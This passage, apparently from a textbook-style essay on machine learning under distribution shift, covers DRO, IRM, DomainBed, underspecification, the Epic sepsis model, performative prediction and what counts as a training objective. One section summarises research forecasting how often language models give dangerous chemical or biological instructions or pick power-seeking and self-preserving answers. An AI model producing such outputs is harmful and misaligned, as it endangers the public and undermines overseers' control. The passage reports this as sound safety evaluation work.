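To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. If h is wrong about a case, then either h* is also wrong about it or the two models disagree, so R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement under Q. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement under P by at most d/2, and the rate under P is at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

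An extreme case shows why the bound needs λ. Suppose the supermarket's mangoes have exactly the same mix of colour and softness as those in Groningen, but every verdict is reversed. No test on unlabelled mangoes could find a difference, so d is zero. A rule with a risk of 6% at the stall has a risk of 94% at the supermarket. For every rule the two risks add up to 100%, so λ is 1, and the bound holds but is useless. Without some labels from Q, only knowledge of the problem can justify assuming that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues find this assumption plausible for tasks such as spam filtering, where users generally agree on what counts as spam.

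The bound can also be very loose when λ is small. In the camera example, suppose the class contains two models that agree on every day scene and disagree on every night scene. They disagree on 10% of scenes under P and 50% under Q, so d/2 is at least 40 points. The bound is then at least 43.8%, but the system's true deployment risk is 11%.

A trainer who has a few labelled examples from deployment can include them in the objective. Ben-David and colleagues weight the average loss on labelled examples from Q by α and the average loss on those from P by 1 − α. The expected value of this sum differs from the deployment risk by at most (1 − α)(d/2 + λ). Raising α reduces this bias but relies more on the smaller sample from Q, so an intermediate value is often best. In their experiments on classifying opinions in text, intermediate values beat using only one source or weighting all examples equally.

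### Objectives for an unknown Q

Sometimes the trainer has no data from Q at all. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) then replaces the average over one distribution by the worst case over a set U of candidates:

$$\min_{h}\;\max_{Q\in U}\; R_Q(h)$$

The guarantee covers Q only if Q is in U. In *group DRO*, U consists of all mixtures of the groups in the training data. The risk on a mixture is an average of the group risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and minimizing the largest group risk limits the risk on every mixture. The trainer therefore doesn't need to know how often drivers will use the camera system at night. But a mixture of day and night contains no fog, so the guarantee doesn't cover fog.

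The table adds a third, more cautious system to the two from before.

| System | Day | Night | 90% day | Half night | Worst group | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 11% | 20% | 13 points |
| Second | 4% | 8% | 4.4% | 6% | 8% | 2 points |
| Third | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 5 points |

Group DRO selects the third system because its worst-group risk is lowest, although it is much worse than the others by day. The last column instead uses *regret*, which is a system's deployment risk for a given Q minus the lowest deployment risk among the available systems for that Q. For driving entirely by day, for example, the third system's regret is 7 − 2 = 5 points. Minimizing the largest regret selects the second system, which is never more than 2 points worse than the best available system.

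Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, recommend replacing ordinary validation on held-out data with regret, because they argue that held-out tests are informative only about a future that resembles the past. Their method evaluates a learning procedure over all the samples it might train on, and over every pair of training and deployment populations that the analyst considers possible. This makes assumptions about extrapolation more explicit, but the analyst has to specify which pairs are possible, and the calculation is often too demanding to carry out.

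Interpolation is also a problem for group DRO. If a network has zero loss on every training example, its training risk on the worst group is zero, so the objective has the same value for a system that will fail at night as for one that won't. The trainer has to prevent exact fitting or choose between models using held-out data from each group.

*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, makes a different assumption. It treats the training data as coming from several *environments* and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. The model consists of a representation φ, which turns the input into features, and a linear classifier w on top:

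$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{such that } w \text{ minimizes } R_e(\cdot\circ\phi) \text{ in every environment } e$$

Suppose the shopper has equal numbers of records from two markets where half the mangoes are good. Some mangoes have a gold sticker. Judging by the sticker gives the right verdict for 90% of mangoes at the first market and 80% at the second, while judging by softness is right for 75% at both. ERM on the combined records picks a rule that follows the sticker whenever the two disagree, and this rule errs 15% of the time. At the supermarket, where somebody puts gold stickers on old stock, the sticker is right for 10% of mangoes, so the same rule errs 90% of the time.

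IRM can detect the problem from the first two records. Under the logistic loss, if a feature is right with probability p, its best weight is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The sticker's best weight is 2.20 at one market and 1.39 at the other, so no single classifier that uses the sticker is optimal at both. Softness has a best weight of 1.10 at both. A model that uses only softness is wrong 25% of the time everywhere, including at the supermarket.

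This works because the stickers' reliability, which later changes, already differs between the two markets. If the sticker had been right for 85% of mangoes at both, nothing in the training data would have led IRM to drop it. IRM also assumes that softness means the same thing at the supermarket as at the markets, which the training data cannot establish. Where stickers remain reliable, ignoring them lowers the shopper's accuracy by 10 points.

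The sticker is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in the training data without causing it. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes reliance on such features, including image backgrounds, rare words and clinical habits, as still quite common across benchmarks. A model that relies on them can have high average accuracy but unacceptably low accuracy for some groups.

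### Do the replacement objectives help?

For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared these objectives with plain ERM under equal conditions. Their test suite, DomainBed, contained seven image datasets, each divided into several *domains*, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried each of nine algorithms with 20 random hyperparameter settings per hidden domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

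ERM did as well as any of the alternatives, and better than previously published results on several of the datasets. On PACS, for example, ERM had an average accuracy of 85.7% on hidden domains, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. Two later papers, *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) and *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), list DomainBed scores that allow a direct comparison of the three objectives:

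| Objective | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5% | 77.5% | 85.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% |
| IRM | 52.0% | 78.5% | 83.5% | 64.3% | 47.6% | 33.9% |
| Group DRO | 52.1% | 76.7% | 84.4% | 66.0% | 43.2% | 33.3% |

Colored MNIST resembles the sticker example, with a digit's colour replacing the sticker. The dataset comes from the paper that introduced IRM, yet IRM scored only half a percentage point above ERM on it, and both were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

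This is partly due to how hyperparameters are chosen. These scores come from models selected on held-out data from the training domains, where a model that uses colour does better than one that ignores it. An objective meant to improve performance on Q is unlikely to succeed if models are selected by their performance on P. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm for unseen domains is incomplete until it includes a rule for choosing its settings. Choosing them on the hidden domain would solve the problem, but that requires labelled deployment data, which the trainer is assumed not to have.

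*ERM++* (2023) strengthened the baseline further, reporting that more carefully tuned ERM outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. The replacement objectives have therefore not reliably done better than ERM on these datasets. ERM is still not a good solution, since an accuracy of 46% on photographs from a new location, as in TerraIncognita, is poor. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* raises the fair objection that, with four or six domains per dataset, an average over hidden domains can't show whether a method prevents the rare, very bad outcomes that a robust objective is meant to prevent.

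### When a lower population risk carries over

One explanation for ERM's success is that, for many shifts, models that do better on P also do better on Q. The new test sets of Recht and colleagues showed this clearly. The ranking of the models hardly changed on either benchmark, and on ImageNet a straight line related the old and new scores:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

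A model that scores 80% on the old test set can be expected to score about 69% on the new one, and each additional point on the old set corresponds to slightly more than one point on the new set. If this linear trend continued, a perfect score on the old set would correspond to only 91% on the new one. Recht and colleagues could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, so small choices in assembling a test set can meaningfully change the accuracy measured on it.

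*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations of this kind for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a task of estimating objects' positions. The correlations held across architectures, training set sizes and training durations. They were weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for tissue images from different hospitals. Where the pattern holds, minimizing the population risk is a sensible way to lower the deployment risk, even though the shift gap remains.

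Models with higher accuracy on the training distribution usually also have higher accuracy on a shifted one, but this relation can reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on a version of Colored MNIST with wrong labels and tested them on cleanly labelled digits with a weaker link between colour and label. When the models fit the wrong labels exactly, those with higher accuracy on the training distribution had lower accuracy on the shifted one. The usual positive relation returned when the training labels were clean or when training stopped before the models fit the wrong labels exactly. The reversal also appeared in a dataset of satellite images.

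Benign overfitting suggests how interpolation can do this. In the earlier laboratory example, the model fitted the label noise using 10,000 weak measurements, and this added only 0.01σ² to the error on new mangoes. If a new instrument gives those measurements 100 times the variance, the same weights add σ² to the error, and the overfitting is no longer benign.

Even when scores on P and Q are correlated across many models, models with equal scores on P can still differ greatly on Q. The earlier linear model had one training example, x = (2, 1) and y = 5. If every input from P is a multiple of (2, 1), the weights (2, 1), (2.5, 0) and (0, 5) have the same population risk as well as the same training risk, and no amount of held-out data from P can distinguish them. If Q includes the input (0, 1), they predict 1, 0 and 5 for it.

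D'Amour and colleagues (2020) named this problem *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that have about the same held-out risk but behave differently in use. In their experiments, networks that differed only in the random seed scored almost equally on ordinary test sets but varied more on tests that imitated conditions of use. Byrd and Lipton's cat and dog networks also disagreed, although their test accuracies were all between 80% and 85%. Among the networks that differed only in the seed, an average of 78% gave the same answer for a test image, and 71% did for an image from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, such as ships.

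### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, in Healthcare IT News, reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's record-keeping software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

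The usual measure for such a model is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, but a University of Michigan team measured 0.63 on 38,455 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

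The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the drop mainly to different ways of labeling sepsis, rather than to a shift gap between Epic's patients and Michigan's. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after the intervention. The same patient record could therefore have a different label in the two evaluations, which makes the change closer to concept shift than to a change of patients. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by using a sign that a doctor already suspected an infection.

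A model's performance also depends on the mix of patients. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. A change in the share of septic patients can't lower the AUROC by itself, because the measure compares one patient with sepsis to one without, however large the two groups are. But the two groups may be harder to tell apart at such hospitals. Published AUROCs for the first version of the model range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

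Epic released a second version in 2022. It trains on each hospital's own past patients, which brings P closer to Q. It also uses the standard clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems and ran the first version alongside it.

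| Version | Evaluation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First | Epic | 0.76–0.83 |
| First | Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.63 |
| First | four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second | Epic, three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| Second | four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.82–0.92 |

This time the results agreed with the developer's figures. The second version was better than the first at every site, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from local training, because Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, and no site ran the new model without local training.

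A single AUROC also hides differences that matter in patient care. To catch 60% of septic patients, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while one other system could set it at 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The evaluation excluded patients who became septic within the first hour before a blood count was available, who accounted for as many as 30% of Michigan's septic encounters. The alerts were live, so they may have influenced the treatment decisions that define a sepsis case, which could make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

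### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Even if test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, a test can miss rare failures that will occur in deployment, because a deployed model may answer far more queries than the test contains. Suppose a language model gives dangerous instructions in response to one query in a million. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of revealing this, while a service that answers a billion queries will produce about 1,000 failures. If the test finds no failures, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows for up to about three million failures in a billion queries.

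Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they studied its Claude models. A model's output is partly random, so a query that usually produces a refusal may produce a dangerous answer one time in ten thousand. They call the chance of the dangerous answer the query's *elicitation probability* p. They estimate p by sampling many answers or, for a specific answer, by computing its probability directly.

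The forecast extrapolates from the worst queries in the test. Let p be the lowest probability of eliciting the dangerous answer among the most dangerous 1/n of queries. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −ln p falls as a power of n. Suppose p is e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000, for the most dangerous 1% of test queries, and e^(−7), about 1 in 1,100, for the most dangerous 0.1%. Then −ln p is multiplied by 0.7 each time n grows tenfold. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.43, so among 100,000 queries we should expect one that produces the dangerous answer about 3% of the time.

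To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are the dangerous kind because they give developers false confidence. In a second experiment, they varied the instructions that adapt a model to a particular job and forecast the highest probability that the model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points.

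These "deployments" were sets of machine-written queries, not real traffic, and were at most a thousand times the size of the tests. Forecasting for billions of queries assumes that the same power law still holds at that scale. The method also addresses only the difference in scale. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries have the same distribution, and suggest approximating this with queries from past use or a small trial release. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it. A kind of query that never occurs in the test does not affect the forecast, just as night scenes do not affect a risk estimate that uses only daytime data.

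## Is there a single deployment distribution to do well on?

The deployment risk is an average over a distribution Q, which gives every possible case a definite probability. Those probabilities are easy to state for a roulette wheel but harder for loan applicants, because each applies at a particular time and nobody drew them from a distribution. Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* that no such distribution exists in social settings, and that researchers who make predictions about people should stop assuming one, even as an idealization.

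### The case against true distributions

The most concrete way to define such a distribution is as a table of frequencies for a whole population. For example, to predict which US residents will commit a crime within a year, we could count how often people with each combination of attributes did so, using everyone in the country over a ten-year period. A dataset of a few thousand people would then be a sample from this table.

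But the table depends on the period. If only a few people share a combination of attributes, counting over 20 years instead of 10 can change their frequency a great deal. Höltgen and Williamson tested how much the period matters by predicting 2018 incomes in the four largest US states. They trained some models on data from 2017 and others on data from 2014 to 2017. Accuracy was nearly the same, but the predictions of well-tuned models differed by at least 10% for about 10% of people.

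Even a table for an agreed period would be a poor target. Suppose that among millions of loan applicants, only three have a certain combination of very high income and other favourable attributes, and two of them defaulted. The table then gives a default probability of 2/3 for that combination. But a bank would probably be wrong to refuse the next such applicant, because people with higher incomes generally default less often. One more repaid loan would lower the frequency to 1/2. The bank wants to learn the general trend, and the ratio among three people is almost no guide to it. Those three loans also won't occur again, whereas the standard theory assumes that the same case can be drawn any number of times.

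Höltgen and Williamson also argue that the usual framework obscures what training optimizes. Textbooks often describe the aim as matching the true distribution or approximating the Bayes optimal classifier. If every loan applicant has a true probability of default, a lower average loss seems to bring a model closer to the truth, and the developer's decisions about whom to include, over what period and with which attributes look like technical details. If there is no true probability, the model is good or bad only for a population that somebody chose, and the developer has to justify that choice.

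Höltgen and Williamson's example is Austria's public employment service, which used a model to help allocate job training. The service answered critics by claiming that the predictions followed "the real chances on the labour market" as far as possible. A low average loss can't support that claim. Höltgen and Williamson cite a study of credit default, rearrest and medical diagnosis in which models with nearly the lowest loss gave predictions for the same person that commonly differed by 20 to 40 percentage points.

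### Learning from a finite population

In the 19th century, the statistician Adolphe Quetelet saw that crime rates hardly changed from year to year and looked for laws of society to explain this. Höltgen and Williamson see a similar inference in machine learning, where people conclude from the success of trained models that old and new data must share a distribution. They offer a theorem to show that this conclusion is unnecessary.

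The theorem concerns a finite population, such as all the mangoes that a market will sell between two dates. The training set consists of l of these cases, and the model will meet the other k. The setting resembles an urn from which someone draws l balls without putting any back. Instead of assigning probabilities, Höltgen and Williamson count how many of the possible draws would mislead a learner. If the class of models has VC dimension v, and at least as many cases remain as the learner drew, the share of draws in which any model's error rates on the two parts differ by more than ε is less than

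$$9\,\frac{(2l)^v}{v!}\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 l/4}$$

As l grows, the exponential factor shrinks much faster than the first factor grows. With a large enough training set, nearly every draw therefore gives every model in the class similar error rates on the cases it was trained on and the cases that remain. For straight lines and 10,000 mangoes, the two rates are within 11.5 percentage points of each other in at least 95% of draws. For 100,000 mangoes, they are within 4 points. Höltgen and Williamson adapted a theorem of Vapnik's that gives the same margins for an unlimited population, so nothing is lost here by giving up the distribution. (The 6 points given earlier for straight lines come from a sharper bound.)

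But a count of draws guarantees nothing about any particular draw. We could read the count as a probability by treating every draw as equally likely, but Höltgen and Williamson point out that this is an additional assumption. It is also doubtful in practice. A bank, for example, trains on past applicants and uses the model on future ones. That is one specific way to divide the population, and it may be one of the misleading ones.

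### How far a selective record can mislead

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error that comes from any particular selection. Take a population of N cases, a model, its loss on each case, and a record that contains l of the cases. Then

$$\text{mean loss in the record} - \text{mean loss in the population} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-l}{l}} \times \sigma$$

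Here σ is the standard deviation of the losses across the population, and ρ is the correlation between a case's loss and an indicator that is 1 if the case is in the record and 0 if it isn't. The indicator's population average is f = l/N, and the record's mean loss is the population average of indicator times loss, divided by f. Subtracting the population's mean loss leaves the covariance of indicator and loss, divided by f. The covariance is ρσ√(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives the formula. The calculation doesn't assume a random draw or a distribution behind the data.

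Suppose a bank will have a million applicants, and its model misjudges 10% of them, which makes σ equal to 0.3. The record contains 10,000 applicants. If ρ is −0.01, the error rate in the record differs from the true rate by −0.01 × √99 × 0.3, or about −3 percentage points, so it is about 7%. The selection that causes this gap would be hard to notice, because the record contains 0.70% of the applicants whom the model misjudges and 1.03% of the others.

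If the bank had chosen 10,000 applicants at random, the correlation would typically have been around 1/√N, or 0.001, and the error around 0.3 points. The selective record estimates the average loss about as accurately as a random sample of 100 applicants would. Even a record covering half the population would be off by 0.3 points if the correlation stayed at −0.01, about the same error as with 10,000 random applicants.

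Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US presidential election. From survey data, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. At that correlation, reports from 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) estimate Trump's share no better than a random sample of about 400. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) describes a similar case from India. A survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated how many adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, with an average error of 37%. A more carefully designed survey with 2,700 respondents had an average error of 14%.

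The formula is a limited guide to data quality. Nobody can calculate ρ from the record alone, because it also depends on the cases outside the record. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to critics of a large survey, objects that the framework covers only errors from biased sampling. Meng himself assumes that the recorded values are correct, so the formula would not have revealed the disagreement over how to label sepsis.

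When ρ is computed on a model's own training examples, it reflects the effect of fitting them as well as how they were selected. If the bank's model fits 10,000 randomly chosen applicants perfectly but misjudges 10% of the population, its training risk is zero and ρ is about −0.034, even though the selection was unbiased. Measuring the model's error on held-out applicants from the same record would separate the effect of fitting from the effect of selection.

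### Why keep the distribution

Defenders of the usual framework can accept Meng's formula and the finite-population theorem and still assume a deployment distribution. All sciences use idealizations, and this one is worth keeping if predictions based on it are right. In the Kaggle competitions, for example, public scores predicted private ones well, as the i.i.d. assumption implies. But the assumption was accurate because Kaggle split its data at random. The new ImageNet test set of Recht and colleagues did not come from a random split, and models were much less accurate on it than on the old one.

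Höltgen and Williamson agree that the idealization works in stable settings. Casinos use roulette because its frequencies stay the same whatever else the players find out. They also think that many languages may be stable enough for the idealization to do little harm, so their argument is weaker for language models than for predictions about people.

Their credit example is also weaker than it first appears. It works against defining a probability as a frequency in a table, but someone who uses the distribution as an idealized model can say that the two defaults were bad luck and that the true risk for such applicants is low, which is what the bank should conclude. The natural reply is that the data don't determine how low the risk is, because models with almost equal accuracy give the same person quite different probabilities.

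This reply is convincing for individual probabilities but much less convincing for risks. The error rate over a million applicants hardly depends on what we assume about three of them. A risk is an average, so it can be well defined even if no individual has a true probability of default.

### Predicting particular cases

The average over an unlimited source might also be the wrong target. *Active Few-Shot Fine-Tuning* (2024) quotes Vapnik's 1982 advice not to solve a more general problem as an intermediate step towards the one of interest. If the shopper only wants to know which of the 40 mangoes in a crate are good, they don't need a rule for every possible mango. Vapnik called the direct approach *transduction*, which *Learning by Transduction* (2013) defines as inference "from particular to particular".

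The shopper then wants a low population risk only because it makes few mistakes in this crate more likely. A rule with a population risk of 6% makes 2.4 mistakes per crate on average. It makes none in about 8% of crates and more than five in about 3%. A rule with a population risk of 7% could easily make fewer mistakes on this crate. If two rules disagree only about mangoes that are both green and soft, and the crate contains none, the shopper has no reason to care which rule has the lower population risk.

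*Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms* (2011) gives Vapnik's formal version. The learner receives m labelled examples and the inputs of u further cases, and the target is the average expected loss on those cases:

$$\frac{1}{u}\sum_{i=m+1}^{m+u} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(x_i), y)\,\big|\,x_i\big]$$

The inputs are now a fixed list, so the target doesn't depend on how often each kind of mango occurs elsewhere. But it still contains a probability for each label, and Höltgen and Williamson reject those probabilities.

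*Iterative Feature Selection In Least Square Regression Estimation* connects transduction to finite populations. Suppose, for example, that a person labels one picture in every k + 1 and an algorithm labels the rest. The usual problem of minimizing population risk is the limit of this problem as k grows without bound. On this view, population risk is a convenient approximation when many cases remain to be predicted.

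Transduction can replace population risk only where someone can list the cases in advance. A company that releases a model for thousands of customers doesn't know what they will ask, so it needs a rule for unseen inputs. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* points out that a transductive method also contains a general rule implicitly, because it can give a prediction for any new case. The practical difference is whether anyone extracts and stores that rule.

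### Predictions that change the outcome

So far, the future cases have been the same whichever model the trainer chooses. That isn't always true. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast of the fastest route can send so many drivers there that the route becomes congested, an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. They replace the single distribution Q with a function D that gives, for each setting θ of the model's parameters, the distribution of cases that results from using that model. The deployment risk, which they call the *performative risk*, becomes

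$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

The parameters now appear twice, because changing the model changes both its predictions and the cases it meets. This allows two definitions of a good model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest risk on the distribution that results from its own use:

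$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)], \qquad \theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable model brings about can't show that another model would be better. Retraining on those data returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that the two definitions can disagree. A feature x is either 1 or −1, and a model with one parameter θ predicts that the coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + θx. The true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where μ is the feature's own effect and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. For the squared loss,

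$$PR(\theta) = \tfrac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$$

This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), which is the optimal model. For the stable model, the prediction has to equal the true probability, so θ = μ + εθ and θ = μ/(1 − ε). A trainer who ignores the effect of predictions would choose θ = μ. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the three models compare as follows for x = 1:

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance in use | Performative risk |
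|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the effect of predictions | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model has the lowest loss even though its predictions are wrong by nearly 7 percentage points, because it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. If heads stood for default and x = 1 for riskier applicants, the optimal model would overstate these applicants' risk and so cause more of them to default. Few banks would want that, so a lower performative risk isn't always desirable, even for the people who train the model.

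Retraining leads to the stable model in this example. If the first model predicts 50% for everyone, the data from its use give θ = 0.2. The next rounds give 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, so each round removes 80% of the remaining distance to 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the distribution is not too sensitive to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a traffic service recommends one of two routes to every driver, and everyone follows the advice. The recommended route is then the slower one, so a service that retrains each day switches its recommendation every day.

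*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the positive result to a wider range of methods. It proves that a procedure that updates its model as data arrive reaches stability if its long-run average loss is no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Its definition of stability also covers random mixtures of models.

### How much the choice of population decides

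In performative prediction, the target depends on the model but isn't arbitrary. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the function D does not change over time, so the same model produces the same distribution whenever it is deployed. For a bank this may hold over a few months, but over 20 years the economy will change how applicants respond to interest rates. A definition of deployment risk therefore still needs to specify a time period.

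The period can also determine which model is better. Suppose a bank has the same number of credit applicants each year. One model misjudges 6% of them in its first year, 8% in its second and 13% in its third, while another misjudges 8% every year. The first model has the lower deployment risk over one year (6% against 8%), but the second has the lower risk over three years (8% against 9%). These error rates are facts about the applicants, but the correct period depends on how long the bank intends to use the model, not on any fact about the applicants.

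Dominitz and Manski therefore require the analyst to specify a "population of prediction interest". Breiman, an early advocate of judging models by their accuracy on test sets, wrote in 2001 that the theory assumes only that the data are drawn i.i.d. from an unknown distribution. Dominitz and Manski suspect he was thinking of cases where that distribution is also the one of interest.

Once someone has fixed the population, the period and what counts as one case, a model's deployment risk is mostly a matter of fact. It is an average over the people who will actually apply, including any effect the model has on them, although nobody can calculate it before they have applied. How much these choices matter depends on how stable the setting is. For a roulette wheel, the risk is the same over almost any period, but Höltgen and Williamson's income models lost accuracy with every year after the one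 they were trained on. The developer of a general-purpose model may not have chosen a population. Several deployment risks are then equally good candidates, and the same models may rank differently depending on which one is used.

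## Can a process have an objective it never computes?

Suppose a developer has settled on a population and a period, so that the distribution P is fully defined. Textbooks would then call low population risk the goal of training, even though no step of the run uses it. Whether they are right depends partly on what "objective" means.

### Four meanings of "objective"

| Meaning | Definition | How to find it |
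|---|---|---|
| Computed quantity | What the algorithm evaluates | Read the code |
| Lowered quantity | What its steps in fact drive down | Watch a run, or disturb it |
| Tracked quantity | What its results would still keep low if the world were different | Change the world and train again |
| Makers' standard | What people judge the process by when they decide whether to keep it | See which versions they keep |

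A simple thermostat shows that what a process computes, what it reduces and what people judge it by can differ. A metal strip bends as it warms and switches off the heating. The device computes nothing, but it reduces the difference between the strip's temperature and the setting. This normally keeps the room at the right temperature too, even when the weather changes. The owner judges the thermostat by whether the room is comfortable. If sunlight falls on the strip, the heating stays off and the room gets cold, although the strip is as warm as the setting requires.

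The computed quantity is the easiest of the four to check, but defining "objective" this way excludes even training risk. For the squared loss, the gradient 2(w·x − y)x uses the prediction error rather than its square, so SGD never has to evaluate the loss. SGD also never averages over the whole sample. Neither training risk nor population risk would therefore be its objective. The definition is also too broad, because the time remaining would be an objective of any program that calculates it only to print it.

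A second distinction matters as much as the four meanings. A *run* is one sequence of steps on one sample, with one starting point and one random order. A *training procedure* A is the rule that assigns a model A(S) to every possible sample S. Its expected population risk is an average over samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S\sim P^n}\big[R_P(A(S))\big]$$

A run may therefore have one objective and the procedure another.

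### Two markets with the same record

The case against population risk starts from a single run. Suppose the shopper wants one verdict for all green mangoes and adopts whichever is right for most of the 11 in the record. This is ERM over two rules, "good" and "bad". At market A, 70% of green mangoes are good, and at market B, 40% are. The chance of a record with six good mangoes and five bad ones is about 13% at A and 15% at B. Given that record, the shopper adopts "good" at either market, which is wrong for 30% of green mangoes at A and 60% at B.

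Every step of the calculation is the same at both markets, as it was for the two identical notebooks. If low population risk were the objective of the run, we would expect the run to change when a different model achieves it, but the run stays the same. Training risk passes this test, because changing enough labels in the record does change the result.

However, the same argument would apply to anyone who pursues a goal through evidence. A doctor who receives a given test result prescribes the same treatment whether the patient has the disease or the laboratory mixed up the samples. The doctor's objective is still to cure the patient, not to match treatments to test results. The argument holds the evidence fixed while the world changes, but normally the evidence changes too. If the shopper starts again with a new record of 11 mangoes from either market, the average results are as follows:

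| Source of the record | Shopper adopts "good" | Error rate at A | Error rate at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market A | 92% of the time | 33% | 58% |
| Market B | 25% of the time | 60% | 45% |

At each market, a rule learned there does better on average than one learned at the other market. With 101 mangoes in the record, the shopper would adopt the better verdict about 98% of the time at market B and almost always at market A.

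To track low population risk, a procedure has to respond to a change in P by returning models that do better under the new P, as ERM does in the example. Different results at the two markets aren't enough, because anti-ERM, which selects the rule with the highest training risk, also produces them. With 11 mangoes, it adopts the worse verdict 92% of the time at A.

The argument and the reply are both sound because they concern different things. Once the record is finished, it determines the run, whatever the market is like. But the procedure leads to different models in different markets, and usually to the better one for each market.

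### Does the reply cover repeated passes?

One-pass SGD can usually recover from misleading examples because it keeps training on new draws from P. If the first 100 examples are misleading, the next 100 will usually correct the error. This is true even if all the examples were on a disk before training began, because the weights don't yet depend on the unused ones. When training repeats a sample, the second pass uses the same misleading examples again. In full-batch training, every step after the first reuses the whole sample.

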